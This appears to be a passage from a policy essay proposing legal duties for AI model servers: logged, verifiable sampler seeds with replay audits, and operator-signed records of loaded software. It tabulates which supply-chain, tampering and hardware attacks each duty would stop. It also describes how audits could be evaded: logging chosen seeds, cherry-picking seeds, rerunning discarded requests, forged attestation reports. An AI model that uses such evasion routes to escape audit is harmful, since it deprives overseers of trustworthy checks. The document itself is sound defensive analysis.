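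Certification suits products that many buyers use unchanged, such as a chip or a commercial inference engine. It suits a hosted service less well because the software may change several times a day. Liability costs a careful company little until something goes wrong. It works reasonably well for a theft that becomes public, but it is weak when someone tampers with a model to alter its answers, because the victims may never find out.

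### A duty on samplers

No AI law now covers the random numbers a model draws. A regulator could fill that gap with a duty like this:

> A company that generates output for others must draw the random numbers from an approved generator. It must log the seed and the sampler settings for each request, restrict access to the log, and delete each entry when it deletes the request.

"Approved" could mean any of several published algorithms, such as those in NIST's SP 800-90A. The duty would apply to whoever runs the model as a service, not to a design firm that runs Stable Diffusion for its own staff.

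An approved generator would not by itself have stopped DiffusionHijack, which bypasses whatever generator the server has. An inspector who checked only for an approved generator would find nothing wrong.

The log is more useful because an auditor could take a request from it, generate the noise from the recorded seed, and rerun the model on a trusted machine. A hijacked picture would not match the result. But malicious code could log a seed of its own choice, and a dishonest company could try many seeds and log the best one.

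One more clause would close most of this gap. Each day the company picks a secret key K and publishes its hash before taking any requests. The customer's software sends a random number u with each request, and the company computes

seed = HMAC(K, i ‖ u)

where HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key with a message, i is the request's number in sequence, and ‖ joins two values. The company fixed K before it saw u, and the customer chose u without knowing K, so neither can pick the result. An auditor who later receives K can check it against the published hash and recompute every seed for that day. The company could still discard a bad result and quietly run the request again under a new number, so each answer should carry its number and the auditor should look for gaps.

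Replaying every request would double the cost of an image service, so an auditor would check a random sample. If an attacker alters m answers and the auditor replays a share p of all requests, the chance of testing at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being tested, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of testing at least one of 300 answers altered by an attacker, but only a 1 percent chance of testing a single altered answer. The method is therefore good at finding a widespread fault but poor at protecting one targeted customer.

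Replaying also requires the prompt and the answer, which a company may have promised not to keep. The company could replay a sample immediately on separate machines, then delete the conversations and keep only the results. The regulator would have to trust those machines or test them with its own requests.

A company could technically meet this duty by logging millions of seeds and never replaying them. Regulators should therefore set a minimum number of replays and require the company to report how many failed.

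### A duty on signed records

A second draft covers everything that a server loads:

> The operator of a production model server must keep a signed record of every program, library, configuration file, firmware version and model file that the server may use. At least two authorised employees must approve each record. The server must block any item that does not match the record, and the operator must recheck running servers daily.

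The record has to be the operator's own, because a rule that accepted a publisher's signature would have let through the October release of LiteLLM, which LiteLLM's genuine release system produced. Under this draft, a new version could not reach a production server until the operator had approved it. This requirement would also have blocked automatic installations of the March release on any server the rule covered.

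An operator that approved the poisoned version within hours would still have installed it. A waiting period for new releases would reduce this risk. To prevent a repeat of the October attack, the approvals should depend on keys stored on separate physical devices, and no single administrator should be able to switch the check off.

At least one large developer already does part of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists among its controls "binary allowlisting", which lets only approved programs run. RAND places that measure at Level 4. Anthropic's example suggests that the duty is practical for a large company, but it doesn't show what it would cost a smaller one.

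An inspector could test compliance in an afternoon. The inspector would pick a server at random, have the operator produce a fresh measurement report for it, and compare the report with the signed record. The inspector could then place a harmless unsigned file on the server and see whether it loaded. This second test would expose an operator whose check only recorded mismatches instead of blocking them, or who automatically signed any new file.

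### Which attacks would the two duties have stopped?

The table assumes that the sampler duty includes regular replays and that both duties applied to the server in question.

| Attack or fault | Sampler duty | Signed-record duty |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionHijack | Replays could reveal it | Blocks the altered code, unless the operator approved it |
| LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026 | No effect | Blocks automatic installation |
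| Malicious model files on Hugging Face | No effect | Blocks them, unless the operator approved them |
| Malicious video sent to vLLM | No effect on the break-in | No effect on the break-in |
| SGLang flaw that exposed weights | No effect | No effect |
| Malicious firmware on Supermicro controllers | No effect | Could reveal it, if a separate chip measures the firmware |
| Bit flips in a graphics chip's memory | Replays could reveal damaged output | No effect |
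| TEE.fail | No effect | No effect, and forged reports could hide altered software |
| Anthropic's compiler fault of 2025 | Replays could reveal it | No effect, because the company had approved the software |

The signed-record duty is better at prevention. It blocks several routes that attackers have used, and it protects both the weights and the output. Its main weakness is that it doesn't protect against undiscovered flaws in approved software such as vLLM or SGLang.

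The sampler duty mostly detects problems after they happen, and nearly all its value comes from the replays. Requiring an approved random-number generator adds little, because nobody has yet harmed users by predicting a sampler's numbers. A regulator with limited time should impose the signed-record duty first. It could then require replays for the largest hosted services and leave the choice of generator to technical guidance.

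### The burden on small firms and volunteers

Security rules can drive small companies out of a market. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the rules for defence contractors and classified work as serious barriers, and that some avoid defence work altogether. Small health care providers also struggled to complete the risk assessments that the law required.

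A threshold based on the number of people who rely on a service would exempt most small operators. It would also match the risk of tampering better than a threshold based on training compute. A company that runs one model in one container might need to sign only a few records per release, and it could do so with free tools such as Sigstore. The rule that two employees must approve each record is harder for a one-person business to meet, but the owner could pay an outside service for the second approval.

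Volunteers who maintain open-source packages should have no duties under either draft. The operator signs its own record, so volunteers would not have to change how they publish code. Operators might still send them thousands of security questions. A regulator could discourage this by stating that an operator cannot pass its responsibility to an unpaid maintainer.

### Rules that go out of date

A law that named one random number generator, chip or file format could force companies to keep using it after researchers had found a flaw. NIST once recommended Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator with a suspected back door. The chemical industry's cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without an update, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.

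The usual remedy is to put the aim in the law and the technical detail in guidance that an agency can revise. The law could require that no unapproved code runs on a production server, and the guidance could list acceptable ways to prove it. Some of RAND's interviewees preferred exact rules because they are easier to follow and enforce, while others found them too rigid. A flexible rule gives a company more room to choose a cheap, weak method, so someone has to review its choice.

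Many of the newest measures have no detailed standard. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's levels with five existing sets of guidance and found gaps in the guidance, including on confidential computing and limits on a model's output rate. A regulator could require such measures now, but companies and inspectors might disagree about what counts as compliance.

### Too few inspectors

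New duties that nobody enforces would mostly burden honest companies, and enforcement takes staff. US health regulators oversee more than a million organisations, but their investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 people at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. The EU's AI Office also has few people for enforcement.

Inspection would be easier in AI because only a small number of companies develop the most capable models. If 60 inspectors each examined ten companies a year, they could cover all the leading developers and several hundred hosting companies. Signed records would also let software do the first comparison, so inspectors could concentrate on mismatches. But automated checks can miss problems, as happened in the payment card industry when approved scanners missed known flaws.

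An AI regulator could recover most of its budget through fees from the companies it oversees, as the US nuclear regulator does. It would have more trouble hiring people who understand firmware and inference engines, because it would struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Shared teams of testers from existing security agencies would help.

### Can a government license model weights?

A licensing rule could apply to publishing weights, exporting them, or running a model as a service. Each raises different legal problems, and in the United States publication is the hardest to restrict.

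The First Amendment strictly limits any rule that makes people ask permission before they speak. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that whether weights count as speech is unsettled. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Someone who publishes weights could argue that researchers also study and learn from them. A government could reply that nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning, and that weights are closer to a machine than to a book.

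Vagle argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections whichever view is right. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, requiring the censor to decide quickly, prove that the film was unprotected, and go promptly to court to uphold a ban. A licensing office for weights could follow similar rules, but it would need enough experts to judge a model within a short deadline.

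On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Lawyers have since debated whether using a model on someone else's server counts as an export. The order restricted who could use the models but did not make the servers more secure.

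Khawam also points out that a developer loses control of weights once it has published them. A licence can therefore delay publication or govern later services, but it cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

A licence to run a hosted service should be easier to defend in a US court if it depends only on security. The operator could say whatever it liked and publish its weights, as long as its servers met the standard. Such a licence would also address tampering, which a ban on publishing weights would not. But inspecting every service before launch would cause long delays, and the signed-record duty could provide much of the same protection without those delays.

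### An advantage for the largest companies

Critics may suspect OpenAI's motives for supporting industry-wide security requirements, because a company with thousands of engineers can afford an audit much more easily than a new competitor can. RAND warns in its study that strict standards could put new competitors at a disadvantage, and that they could slow American developers while Chinese ones face lighter rules.

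The two draft duties would favour large companies less than licensing would, because a new company could start work without waiting for permission. A small hosting company might even benefit, because it could show customers an inspector's results instead of asking them to trust an unfamiliar name.

Requiring attested hardware is the option most likely to strengthen dominant firms. It would tie operators to the few manufacturers whose chips support attestation, and those manufacturers could charge more once the law required their products. A regulator could reduce this risk by accepting other evidence, such as the results of replaying requests on a trusted machine, from operators that use different chips.
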